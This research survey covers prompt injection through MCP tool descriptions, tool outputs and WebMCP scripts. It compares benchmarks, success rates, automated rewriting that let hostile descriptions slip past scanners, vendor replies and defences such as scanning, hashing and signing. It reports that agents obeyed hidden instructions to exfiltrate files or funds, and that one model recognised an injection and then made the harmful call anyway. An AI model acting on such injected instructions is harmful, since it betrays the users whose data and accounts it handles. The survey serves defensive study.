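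MCPTox took InjecAgent's attack instructions, which Zhan and colleagues had written for tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b, these instructions succeeded in 0.1% of tests with reasoning on and in none with it off, while MCPTox's own descriptions succeeded in 41.8% and 14.0% respectively. The proposed explanation is that an output is the most recent thing the model has read, while a description is one entry in a long list. Invariant Labs had found descriptions slightly easier to exploit than outputs, but with text written for the purpose. The MCPTox experiment shows that a test set written for outputs can badly understate the risk from descriptions. It cannot settle whether descriptions or outputs are more dangerous, because it used one small model and only moved text from outputs to descriptions.

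MCPTox gave every agent the same fixed tool descriptions. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to revise each description several times, based on feedback from trial runs and from a model acting as a security scanner. They used 548 MCPTox cases in which the hostile tool is supposed to stay unused, and counted an attack as successful when the agent called the legitimate tool the attacker had chosen.

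Their best-known figure, 84.2%, comes from a single run on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. The original MCPTox descriptions scored 48.2% in the same set-up. Revising the descriptions raised the rate about as much on DeepSeek-V3, from 44.8% to 78.4%, but made almost no difference on DeepSeek-R1, where the rate went from 66.0% to 66.7%.

The revised descriptions were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as the judging model, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the original descriptions and 1.0% of the revised ones. Another detection method caught more, but its rate still fell from 77.4% to 31.4%. A scanner's score on fixed examples is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an attacker who can test against scanners first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors built on stronger models caught more of their descriptions.

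### The same goals through different routes

MCPTox records what a model tries to do, whereas *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent act and counts only the harmful calls it completes. The agents used working tools, 304 ordinary and 405 hostile, on 65 user tasks such as searching for research papers. After each of 2,000 attack tests, the researchers inspected the agent's workspace, for instance to see whether a file had changed.

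The average success rate across ten models and 12 kinds of attack was 40.35%, but the attacks differ greatly in how much harm they do. The most successful kind, at 76.5%, is a tool that requests information it does not need, which in the paper's example is just the name of the language model. Instructions in a tool's description succeeded 20.2% of the time, and instructions in data retrieved by a benign tool succeeded 20.0% of the time.

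Those two averages are nearly equal, but individual models behaved very differently depending on where the instructions were.

| Model | Hostile tool's description | Hostile tool's output, posing as the user | Hostile tool's output, posing as an error | Data retrieved by an honest tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
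| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in a hostile tool's output, but it obeyed instructions in the tool's description nearly half the time. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. The attacks drew on the same six goals, but their wording also differed, since only the outputs included a pretext. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of location, but it is still strong evidence that a good result on one route does not predict a good result on the other.

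Zhang and colleagues also tried to solve a problem that AgentDojo had exposed, which is that an incompetent agent can look secure. They multiply the share of user tasks an agent completes under attack by the share of attacks that fail:

Net Resilient Performance = tasks completed under attack × (1 − attack success rate)

GPT-5 completed 84.3% of its tasks, and 37.2% of the attacks on it succeeded. Multiplying its completion rate by the share of attacks that failed (0.843 × 0.628) gives a score of about 53%, the highest in the study. Only 19.7% of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, but it completed 34.1% of its tasks and scored 27%.

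They tested one defence, a classifier trained to spot risky exchanges between agents and tools. It cut the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also interrupted legitimate work, so agents completed 48.9% of their tasks instead of 56.5%. As a result, the combined score rose by barely one point.

### Seven applications

These benchmarks vary the model but not the software around it. Users, however, choose an application, which controls how much of a tool description to display, whether to check it and when to ask for approval. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 kinds of attack on platforms from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. It reports that some attacks worked on all three, while the results of others varied considerably with the host and the model.

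Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven applications in November 2025. The paper calls them clients, although the protocol calls them hosts. The team focused on tool poisoning because they had scored threats to MCP systems and rated it among the most severe. They saw MCPTox as a measure of models and wanted to know what the applications added. They give MCPTox's size as 1,312 test cases, apparently an earlier count.

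The researchers set up a server with four hostile tools. They wrote the tool descriptions to make the agent read private files, keep a log of the user's other tool calls, show a deceptive link, or download and run a script. They then made an ordinary request and rated the outcome as safe, partial (the attack ran with warnings or limits) or unsafe.

| Application | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
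|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
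| Cursor | Several, on default settings | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their results differed, partly because of the software. When the hostile tool asked for a deceptive link, Claude Desktop refused to produce one. Continue produced it, but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Claude Code was safe because it runs in a text terminal, where the researchers found that it could not create a clickable link. They also warn that in the file-reading attack, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Langflow could all let a tool obtain sensitive files if the user had given them access to the file system.

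Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They say they used the same model everywhere except in Gemini CLI, but their list of test configurations shows other models in Cursor and Langflow, and a second model in Cline. The three applications that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no unsafe results. Cursor, which ran different models, did much worse, so either the application or the models could explain the difference.

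Each rating is also a single verdict, reported without the number of attempts or a success rate. Some are debatable. Claude Desktop's "partial" for logging means that the tool remained available if the user asked for it, not that it ran by itself. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the tester had to ask for it. That result would show what the applications allow more than how strongly the description influences the agent.

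The researchers rated how much of a tool call each application showed before the user approved it. Visibility was low in Cursor and Langflow, high in Cline and partial in the other four. Cursor sent the private files in a parameter that the user did not see, as in Invariant Labs' original experiment seven months earlier. Claude Desktop displayed every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long one, so stolen text could be out of view. The paper's introduction describes the same flaw in Cline, which is hard to reconcile with its "high" rating.

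Cline and Claude Code also showed tool descriptions on a settings page when the user first set up a server, but not when the user had to approve a call. The researchers assume that people who approve calls all day stop reading them. This is plausible, but they tested applications, not users.

A static check examines a tool's definition before the model reads it. The researchers tested for such checks by registering tools with obviously suspicious descriptions and watching for a rejection or a warning. They also looked for any validation beyond checking the definition's data format. Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue, Claude Code and Langflow accepted everything, so the researchers judged that they had no static validation. Cline and Gemini CLI were rated "partial" because they caught some obvious cases, but none of the seven scanned descriptions systematically.

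Claude Desktop therefore had no static checks but was still among those with the best results. The paper attributes its protection to the model, which read the hostile description and declined to follow it, so that protection would change if the company changed the model. Cline's protection may also have come from its model. The paper credits Cline with software that matches known attack patterns, but the warning it quotes as evidence begins "I need to address an important security concern", which is also how a chat model might phrase a refusal.

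A static check would work the same way whichever model the user chose, but it would have limits, since MCP-ITP's revised descriptions got past most of the scanning applied to them.

### WebMCP lets a page's scripts write descriptions

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets web pages offer tools to an agent working in a browser. An online shop might offer one tool that reads the basket and another that applies a coupon, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press. The page's scripts register the tools, and the list can change while the agent is working.

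This widens the group of people who can supply a description. In MCP, descriptions ordinarily come from the operator of a server that the user or an employer chose to connect. A web page often runs scripts from several outside companies, such as advertisers and content-delivery services. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) assumes that an attacker controls one of those scripts. The script can add a tool with its own description or replace one of the site's tools, even if the user installs nothing and the site's owner writes nothing malicious.

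The team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article, sending a sales report, checking out at a shop and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker's address.

Replacing a legitimate tool succeeded in 94% or 100% of runs, depending on the method. The model has little chance of avoiding the replacement, because it is given only that tool, under the expected name. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested for comparison, did no better than the newer models. But the replacement usually broke the workflow, and agents finished the user's task in fewer than a fifth of runs, so a user might notice that something was wrong.

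Adding a tool with instructions in its description succeeded less often, in 59% of runs, but left far fewer signs. Agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks. Here the success rate did depend on the model, falling from 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% with Claude Opus 4.6 but rising slightly from 72% with GPT-4o to 78% with GPT-5.4. It also depended on timing, falling from 82% when the description was present before any sensitive information to 28% when it arrived just before the agent's last step.

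Lee and colleagues then added two restrictions outside the model. One stopped a script from registering a tool under a name another source had already taken, and the other limited the data a third party's tool could receive. No attack succeeded after that, although the model was as easy to mislead as before. In most attempts the agent still called the hostile tool, but the call carried no data to the attacker. Both restrictions ran in the researchers' test software, so their drawbacks in a real browser are unknown.

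The tests used a script that imitates WebMCP rather than the version built into Chrome, so the results may differ in a real browser. The objection critics raised about local MCP servers also applies here, because a hostile script can already read much of the page. WebMCP could also give the script access to things the agent knows from elsewhere, such as the contents of an earlier email or the reason for a purchase.

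### Tool outputs and live accounts

By 2026, tests of tool outputs had also become more realistic. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own machines. The agent had working Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack accounts, all controlled by the researchers, as well as local files and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. In 169 attacks, the researchers tried to make the agent take actions such as forwarding private email, turning off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency.

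An attack counted as successful if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged each run. Where the goal had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked records such as sent mail and wallet transactions.

| Model (number of tests in brackets) | Group chats (15) | Links to code repositories (4) | Local documents (50) | Email (50) | Tutorials on the web (50) | All channels (169) |
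|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 6% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 34% | 20% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12% | 20% | 29.6% |

The group chat attacks succeeded because of how the application labelled messages. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in a group as coming from the user, while it labelled tool outputs as tool results. A stranger in a WhatsApp group therefore had the user's authority, and even a model that ranked its sources correctly would have obeyed. This labelling accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without the group chats, the attack success rate for that model would be 3 in 154, or about 2%.

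The team also tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack, and on a separate set of ordinary tasks it interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the dangers in their own tests, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection.

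None of LivePI's channels is a tool description.

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against the version called Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol, generated by a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The August figures do not cover OpenAI's latest models, since it has now released GPT-6 Astra, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

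Anthropic uses an outside benchmark as well as its own tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues report that Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark drawn from a public competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks, and with attacks adapted to coding, computer-use and browser agents. The organisers keep most of that benchmark private so that developers cannot train on it, which also prevents outsiders from checking what it covers.

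The outside studies allow a comparison between routes for Google's models, though they tested different versions. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29.6% of LivePI's tests, and hostile tool descriptions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% of the WebMCP runs.

The accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic tests describe attacks through tool outputs and other retrieved content. TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses. Neither account mentions hostile tool descriptions or rules them out. A low rate in a system card is therefore no evidence that a model would resist a hostile description, especially given how much GPT-5's results differed between the two routes in MCP Security Bench.

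### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Ranking 84.2%, 40.35% and 3.77% doesn't show that one attack or model is worse than another, because a success rate depends on which tests are included and what counts as success. In an invented example, researchers run 100 tests of the same attack on one agent. In 20 of them, the model produces garbled output that no tool could use. In 40, it writes the call that the attacker wanted. The application blocks some of those calls and others fail, so the attacker achieves the goal in only 15 tests. These results give at least four success rates: 40% for writing the call and 15% for achieving the goal, or 50% and 18.75% if the garbled tests are excluded.

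| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate | Studies that count in a similar way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls, leaving out garbled outputs | 40 of 80 | 50% | Wang and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Harmful calls, in all tests | 40 of 100 | 40% | |
| Completed harm, in all tests | 15 of 100 | 15% | Zhang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Completed harm at least once in ten attempts | 1 − 0.85¹⁰ | 80% | |

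The last row assumes that every attempt has the same independent 15% chance of success. Some real attacks will never work however often the attacker repeats them, but a stranger who can send ten emails is still more likely to succeed than one who can send a single email. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's attack success rate on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark was 0.1% after one attempt and stayed near zero after 100. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over single attempts, so it can't be compared with a rate for 100 attempts.

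The measured rate also depends on how strong the attack is. If the researchers in the example revised their text until it worked better, completed attacks might rise from 15 to 30 without any change in the agent. That is roughly what happened to DeepSeek-V3 when Li and colleagues replaced fixed descriptions with adapted ones. A low rate of completed attacks is better evidence of security when the attacker adapts than when the test uses a fixed list of old attacks.

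Claude Opus 4.6 appears in three of these sets of results, with rates of 38% for hostile descriptions in the WebMCP study, 10.7% in LivePI and about 18% after one attempt on Agent Red Teaming. These rates come from different routes, applications and attacks, so none of them is the model's true rate.

Success rates can differ widely between papers even for the same type of attack on the same model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the basic MCPTox descriptions that tried to trigger an extra action succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo 1.2% of the time. Li and colleagues measured 48.2% when they used MCPTox's descriptions for the same type of attack on that model. The two teams' results for o1-mini were close, at 56.7% and 59.5%, which suggests that something specific to GPT-3.5-turbo differed between the set-ups. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap within one study. A tool that relied on a "read-only"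 label to seem safe succeeded in 6% of runs across the four tasks, but in 87% of runs in a follow-up that used one task and a tool with a different name.

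## 2026: who is responsible for checking tool descriptions

An MCP software library receives a tool description from the server, an agent framework often converts it into the format the model expects, and the host places it in the model's context. Any of the three could check it. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues found that none of seven applications scanned descriptions systematically. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, looked for checks in agent frameworks. They found that none of the frameworks checked descriptions on purpose, and published their results that November. The four organisations that received the researchers' reports rejected all of them.

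### Nearly ten thousand runs

In each run, Shaikh and Montaruli gave an agent an ordinary task and connected it to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one hostile. The legitimate server had three tools for handling files and two for sending web requests. The agent could read a folder containing a made-up secret, and a separate web server stood in for the attacker's and recorded every request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a request reached that web server, or if the agent made a tool call that served the attack, such as one containing the attacker's address or one opening a planted file.

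The researchers wrote 45 attack scenarios, 26 of which put the instructions in a tool's description. They planned to run each scenario on 18 models through 11 agent frameworks and, for comparison, through OpenAI's API without a framework. These 12 set-ups made 9,720 planned runs. Errors spoiled 237 of them, and the researchers skipped 268, mostly because some set-ups did not support GPT-5.5. Of the remaining 9,215 attacks, 2,113 (22.9%) succeeded.

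| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all 9,215 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a harmful tool call | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the attacker's web server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| A request delivered the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Verified theft therefore occurred in fewer than 3% of runs, which probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the runs in the top row, the agent called a tool on the hostile server, which logged the call but had no working web function. In a real attack, the server's operator would have received whatever the call contained. The number of additional thefts is unknown because a call could count even if it contained only the attacker's address. In another 290 runs, the agent opened a planted file but sent nothing.

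Shaikh and Montaruli criticise earlier benchmarks for measuring what a model tries to do instead of what happens. In their own tests, the calls they counted did run, but for nearly two thirds of the successes the call is the only evidence of harm. A second full set of runs gave similar results, with an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the original and the same outcome in 93.5% of individual runs.

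### Models differ far more than agent frameworks

Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 2 of 465 runs (0.4%) and against Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 runs, and the model explicitly refused 223 times, citing the hostile description. The success rate against Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 14.5%. But newer models were not always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, about twice that for Mistral Large 2.

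Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible cause is how much effort each developer put into alignment, although they did not measure this. Some of the low rates, such as 3.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.1% for Gemma 3 27B, may instead reflect agents that were bad at the tasks. The study did not test how well any agent worked without an attack, and AgentDojo had already shown that an incompetent agent can look secure. DeepSeek-R1 had obeyed about 66% of the hostile descriptions in Li and colleagues' tests, although those used different attacks and a different measure of success.

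In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful tool call anyway.

The agent frameworks made much less difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was OpenAI's interface with no agent framework, at 25.3%, so on average the other eight offered about as much protection as using no framework. For a typical model, though, the highest and lowest rates among the nine set-ups were about 10 percentage points apart, and for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points. A developer who has already settled on a model may still get a different result by changing the agent framework.

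Three agent frameworks fell outside the range, none because of a deliberate defence:

| Agent framework | Success rate | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completed the outgoing call that the model had requested |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions |

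Pydantic AI's rule ended 250 runs before any input reached the model. Attacks succeeded in 123 of the remaining 492 runs (25.0%), which is close to the rate for the other agent frameworks, though the remaining runs have a different mix of scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli say AG2's low rate is not a reason to choose it for security, because the model still produced the harmful call and a software change could let it through.

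The researchers' code complicates this comparison. In 14 of the scenarios, the hostile server reused the name of a legitimate tool. For five agent frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the hostile version whenever names clashed. They did this because the frameworks' own connectors would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools, which might have stopped some attacks in ordinary use.

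The tests had other limits. Each consisted of a single user request, and only data theft counted as harm. The scenarios came from published techniques, so a model may have scored well because its training data included similar attacks. The scenarios were also fixed, so the 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 does not show how that model would perform against an attacker who keeps revising descriptions, as Li and colleagues did. Developers have since replaced some of the models, including GPT-5.5.

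Shaikh and Montaruli also read the agent frameworks' code. All 11 passed tool descriptions to the model without examining their content. None limited their length, let a developer supply a list of approved descriptions, or compared a server's descriptions with those it had sent before. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call but does not inspect the text that led to it. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do but leaves the hostile description in the context.

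### Five reports, all rejected

Before publishing, the researchers sent five reports to four organisations.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software library | Change after approval | Hosts should review tool calls, and an attacker controls the notices of changes |
| LangChain | Authenticity of what servers supply | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides |
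| LangChain | Skipped validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Altered tool schemas | The attacker must already control a server, and AutoGen's documentation calls servers trusted |
| deepset, which makes Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet an outside server as they would any outside service |

Microsoft's reply was about AutoGen, but the experiments used AG2, a related but separate agent framework. deepset did agree to make the risk clearer in its documentation.

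Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum" in which each layer passes responsibility to the next, but the replies agree more than that suggests. The MCP maintainers said protection belongs in the host, while Microsoft and deepset left the decision to whoever connects the server. LangChain wrote that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Shaikh and Montaruli take this to mean that model providers should do the checking, but the reply they quote does not mention model providers. Together, the replies leave the checking to the people who build an application and choose its servers. Microsoft's June guidance did the same when it advised companies to review changes to important tool descriptions. But most of the applications Huang and colleagues tested had no such check.

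Server makers set similar limits on their threat models. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for the company's password and key store, lists tool poisoning, changes after approval and tool shadowing as risks. But it excludes the underlying AI model from the threat model.

### The case for trusting the server

The vendors' argument is strongest for local servers, as critics of the 2025 demonstrations had noted. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so a library that checked the server's descriptions would not stop its code from doing harm.

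This objection applies to the experiment itself. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their hostile server locally, so unless it was sandboxed, its code could have taken the secret without involving a model. They respond, correctly, that the same descriptions travel over web connections to remote servers, but they did not test remote servers.

There are also good reasons to keep such checks out of a general-purpose library. Its maintainers cannot know what a particular description should say. A company that runs its own server may want to give the model detailed directions, and a library that removed some of them could break the tool in a way that is hard to trace. The host has more information, including the user's request and which other tools are connected. A weak filter in the library might also lead developers to think someone else had dealt with the problem.

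The case is weaker for remote servers, whose operators have no code on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol policy reflects this difference, ruling out some reports about local connections unless an attacker could exploit the same flaw remotely or use it to escape a sandbox.

Calling a server trusted also assumes that somebody can vet it. A programmer who builds an application with Haystack can print the list of tools and read every description, so deepset's expectation is reasonable for its direct customers. However, the application's users may never see that list.

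deepset's comparison with other outside services also breaks down after installation. An ordinary program doesn't read a service's documentation while it runs, so nothing happens if the provider rewrites a page overnight. An agent loads the current description each time it starts, and may act on the new text before any person has read it. Vetting a server once therefore settles less than vetting an ordinary service.

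The MCP maintainers correctly noted that a hostile server could fail to announce a change, but a client can still check for changes by requesting the tool list again and comparing it with the old one. The maintainers proposed reviewing tool calls instead, which depends on the reviewer seeing the whole call and knowing what it should contain. In the WhatsApp demonstration of 2025, the user reviewed the call and approved it because the stolen messages were out of view.

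### What the July 2026 specification requires

Shaikh and Montaruli write that the MCP specification leaves security to implementers and has no mandatory requirements for handling descriptions. They cite the original version of November 2024 as the current one. A new version came out on 28 July 2026, four days after their tests ended. It still has no rule on the content of descriptions, but it does contain binding security rules on other matters. Model Context Protocol sets out these duties for tools:

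| Subject | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| Tool inputs | Servers validate them | MUST |
| Tool outputs | Servers sanitise them | MUST |
| Tool outputs | Clients validate them before the model reads them | SHOULD |
| Sensitive operations | Clients ask the user to confirm | SHOULD |
| Tool calls | Clients show the user the inputs and keep a log | SHOULD |
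| Text of a description | None | |

The July version of MCP places binding security requirements on servers. An Internet-Draft submitted in June to the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards, therefore goes too far for that version in stating that MCP has no normative security requirements. But the requirements on servers offer little protection from a hostile operator, because someone who writes a malicious tool will not sanitise its output.

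The specification recommends that clients check a tool's output before giving it to the model, but has no equivalent advice about the tool's description, which the model reads earlier and may read in every conversation. A rule for descriptions would be technically possible, since the July version already requires clients that connect over the web to inspect tool definitions, though only for formatting. These clients must reject any definition that breaks the format rules for a new feature that copies parameters into the request's headers.

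A rule on content would be much harder to write, partly because the specification encourages descriptions that guide the model. Under the July version, a server can no longer rely on a continuing session to remember, for example, a shopping basket. It can instead give the model a basket identifier to use in later calls. Model Context Protocol advises stating in the tool's description how long the basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

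Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dozens of revisions, and none concerns the safety of tool descriptions. The main security changes deal with authorisation. For instance, clients must check which service issued an authorisation response when the response identifies it, and must not reuse one service's client credentials with another. These rules help prevent an attacker from misdirecting a login, but they do not restrict what a properly authorised server writes in its descriptions.

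The project gave more thought to advance review in MCP Apps, an extension in the same release that lets servers supply interactive pages for the host to display. Tools declare their page templates ahead of time, so hosts can review the templates for security before anything runs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool descriptions also arrive before the tool runs, so a host could review them at the same stage.

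Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (November 2025) had already acknowledged that MCP could not enforce its security principles at the protocol level. In May 2026, the NSA also placed responsibility on implementers, writing that secure defaults have to come from the way people build MCP systems.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version moved still more of the work onto developers. One example is the identifier that replaces a session. It is ordinary text in the conversation, so an injection might plant or read one, and Kale warns that it could then serve as a valid credential. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, servers with user accounts should check the caller's permission every time, which would stop a stolen identifier from working for somebody else. This guidance is not binding, so the protection depends on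 each developer following it.

Work on changes to tools after approval has begun but has not produced a rule. In June 2026, a group that studies threats to the Model Context Protocol adopted the protocol's *Security Charter*, which covers whether a changed tool should count as a new version, require fresh approval or be treated as a security event. The group's agenda listed the topic as open, with nobody assigned to lead it. It also listed a draft proposal for servers to prove their identity before a client uses them. The copy of the charter on the project's site in November still included changes after approval in the group's scope.

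### Scanning descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that agent frameworks scan descriptions, record them and flag any change. They tested the scanning step with a simple scanner that does not need a language model. It looks for encoded text, wording typical of instructions, and descriptions of more than 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers, nine public and one of their own.

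The scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged nine harmless descriptions (7.2%). Its search for instruction-like wording caught all 20. Some of the 25 it missed carried the attack outside the description, where it did not search. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model which of two similar tools to use. Reviewers of ChatGPT plugins had the same difficulty in 2023, because good documentation also contains instructions.

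How useful such a scanner is depends on who handles its alarms. A developer who connects those ten servers has nine harmless descriptions to reread, which takes an afternoon at most. False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry that rejects tools automatically. Suppose it holds 100,000 descriptions, 100 of them hostile, and the scanner performs as it did in the test. It would catch 44 of the hostile descriptions and flag about 7,200 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 160 would be genuine.

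A determined attacker could also run the scanner before publishing, and Li and colleagues had shown that automatic revision makes malicious descriptions much harder to detect. Shaikh and Montaruli tested only fixed attacks, so their result does not show how much of the 44.4% would remain if attackers revised their descriptions to avoid detection. They describe scanning as a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder.

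The researchers also suggest that the protocol label text as either prose or instructions, so that clients can treat the two differently. But a hostile operator could label instructions as prose. Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers had already warned in March that an untrusted server can lie in its annotations. They were then considering five proposals for new annotations or similar labels. One, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had found gaps while running MCP in their own products.

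### Recording and signing descriptions

Change detection compares a tool's current hash with the one recorded at approval, so nobody has to decide which wording is suspicious. Invariant Labs offered this in a separate scanner in 2025, and Shaikh and Montaruli want agent frameworks to build it in.

They found that all 12 set-ups requested the list of tools at most once per session. The check would therefore add very little work, but the client would have to keep its hashes between sessions, because it would have no second list to compare within a single session. The July specification also lets a server show different tools to users with different permissions, so a company could not rely on one approved list for all its staff.

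The check also cannot help if the description was already hostile when the user approved it. If a server updates its tools every week, people may start approving the changes without reading them.

Some forms of pinning record a server's identity rather than its tool descriptions. In its advice on MCP, Trail of Bits recommends "trust on first use", in which the client records a server's certificate or cryptographic fingerprint at the first connection and expects the same one afterwards. This stops an impostor from taking the server's place, but it would not reveal that the genuine operator had rewritten a description, because the certificate or fingerprint would stay the same.

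Signed definitions combine the two ideas. The publisher signs the description cryptographically, so the client can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, protects tool definitions against impersonation and changes after approval by using OAuth, a common system for granting one service limited access to another. It also adds policy-based access rules.

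A signature would protect users if an attacker broke into an honest publisher's server but did not obtain the signing key. It does not show that the text is safe, since a malicious publisher can sign a malicious description. Its value depends on whether the client has a reason to trust the signer, such as the signer being on a company's list of approved suppliers. A signature also makes it harder for a publisher to deny having written a description, which would help investigators after an attack.

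### Asking a person

With each of these methods, someone must still decide whether to accept a flagged, changed or newly signed description. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but developers of autonomous agents often see confirmation as an obstacle. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers reported in March that these developers rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want more information about tools than the protocol provides. At that time, no MCP client displayed annotations when asking for approval, so users could not see even the limited warnings servers already supplied.

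Approving descriptions would interrupt people less often than approving calls, because an agent may make hundreds of calls with a tool whose description changes twice a year. The approver can also read the description when no task is waiting on the decision. This suits a company with a security team better than a person at home, who may not know why a calculator tool should never request a file. Approving descriptions would not stop malicious instructions in an email retrieved by a legitimate tool, so calls with serious consequences would still need their own check.

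### Whether agents will always be susceptible

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that models are unlikely to learn to ignore every hostile description. If they did, it would matter much less who checks the descriptions. Abdelnabi was one of the researchers who named indirect prompt injection in 2023. The 2026 paper challenges the usual account of the problem, in which a model mistakes data for instructions.

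Their example is an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious command, so the right response depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that ignores everything in emails would also ignore a genuine approval. Similarly, a tool description may request a document because the tool needs it or because the tool's operator wants to steal it.

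Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether information should be shared depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it was originally shared. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer. The researchers extend the theory to any action an agent takes. An attacker succeeds either by misrepresenting one of these facts, for instance by forging the user's permission, or by persuading the agent that an exception is justified.

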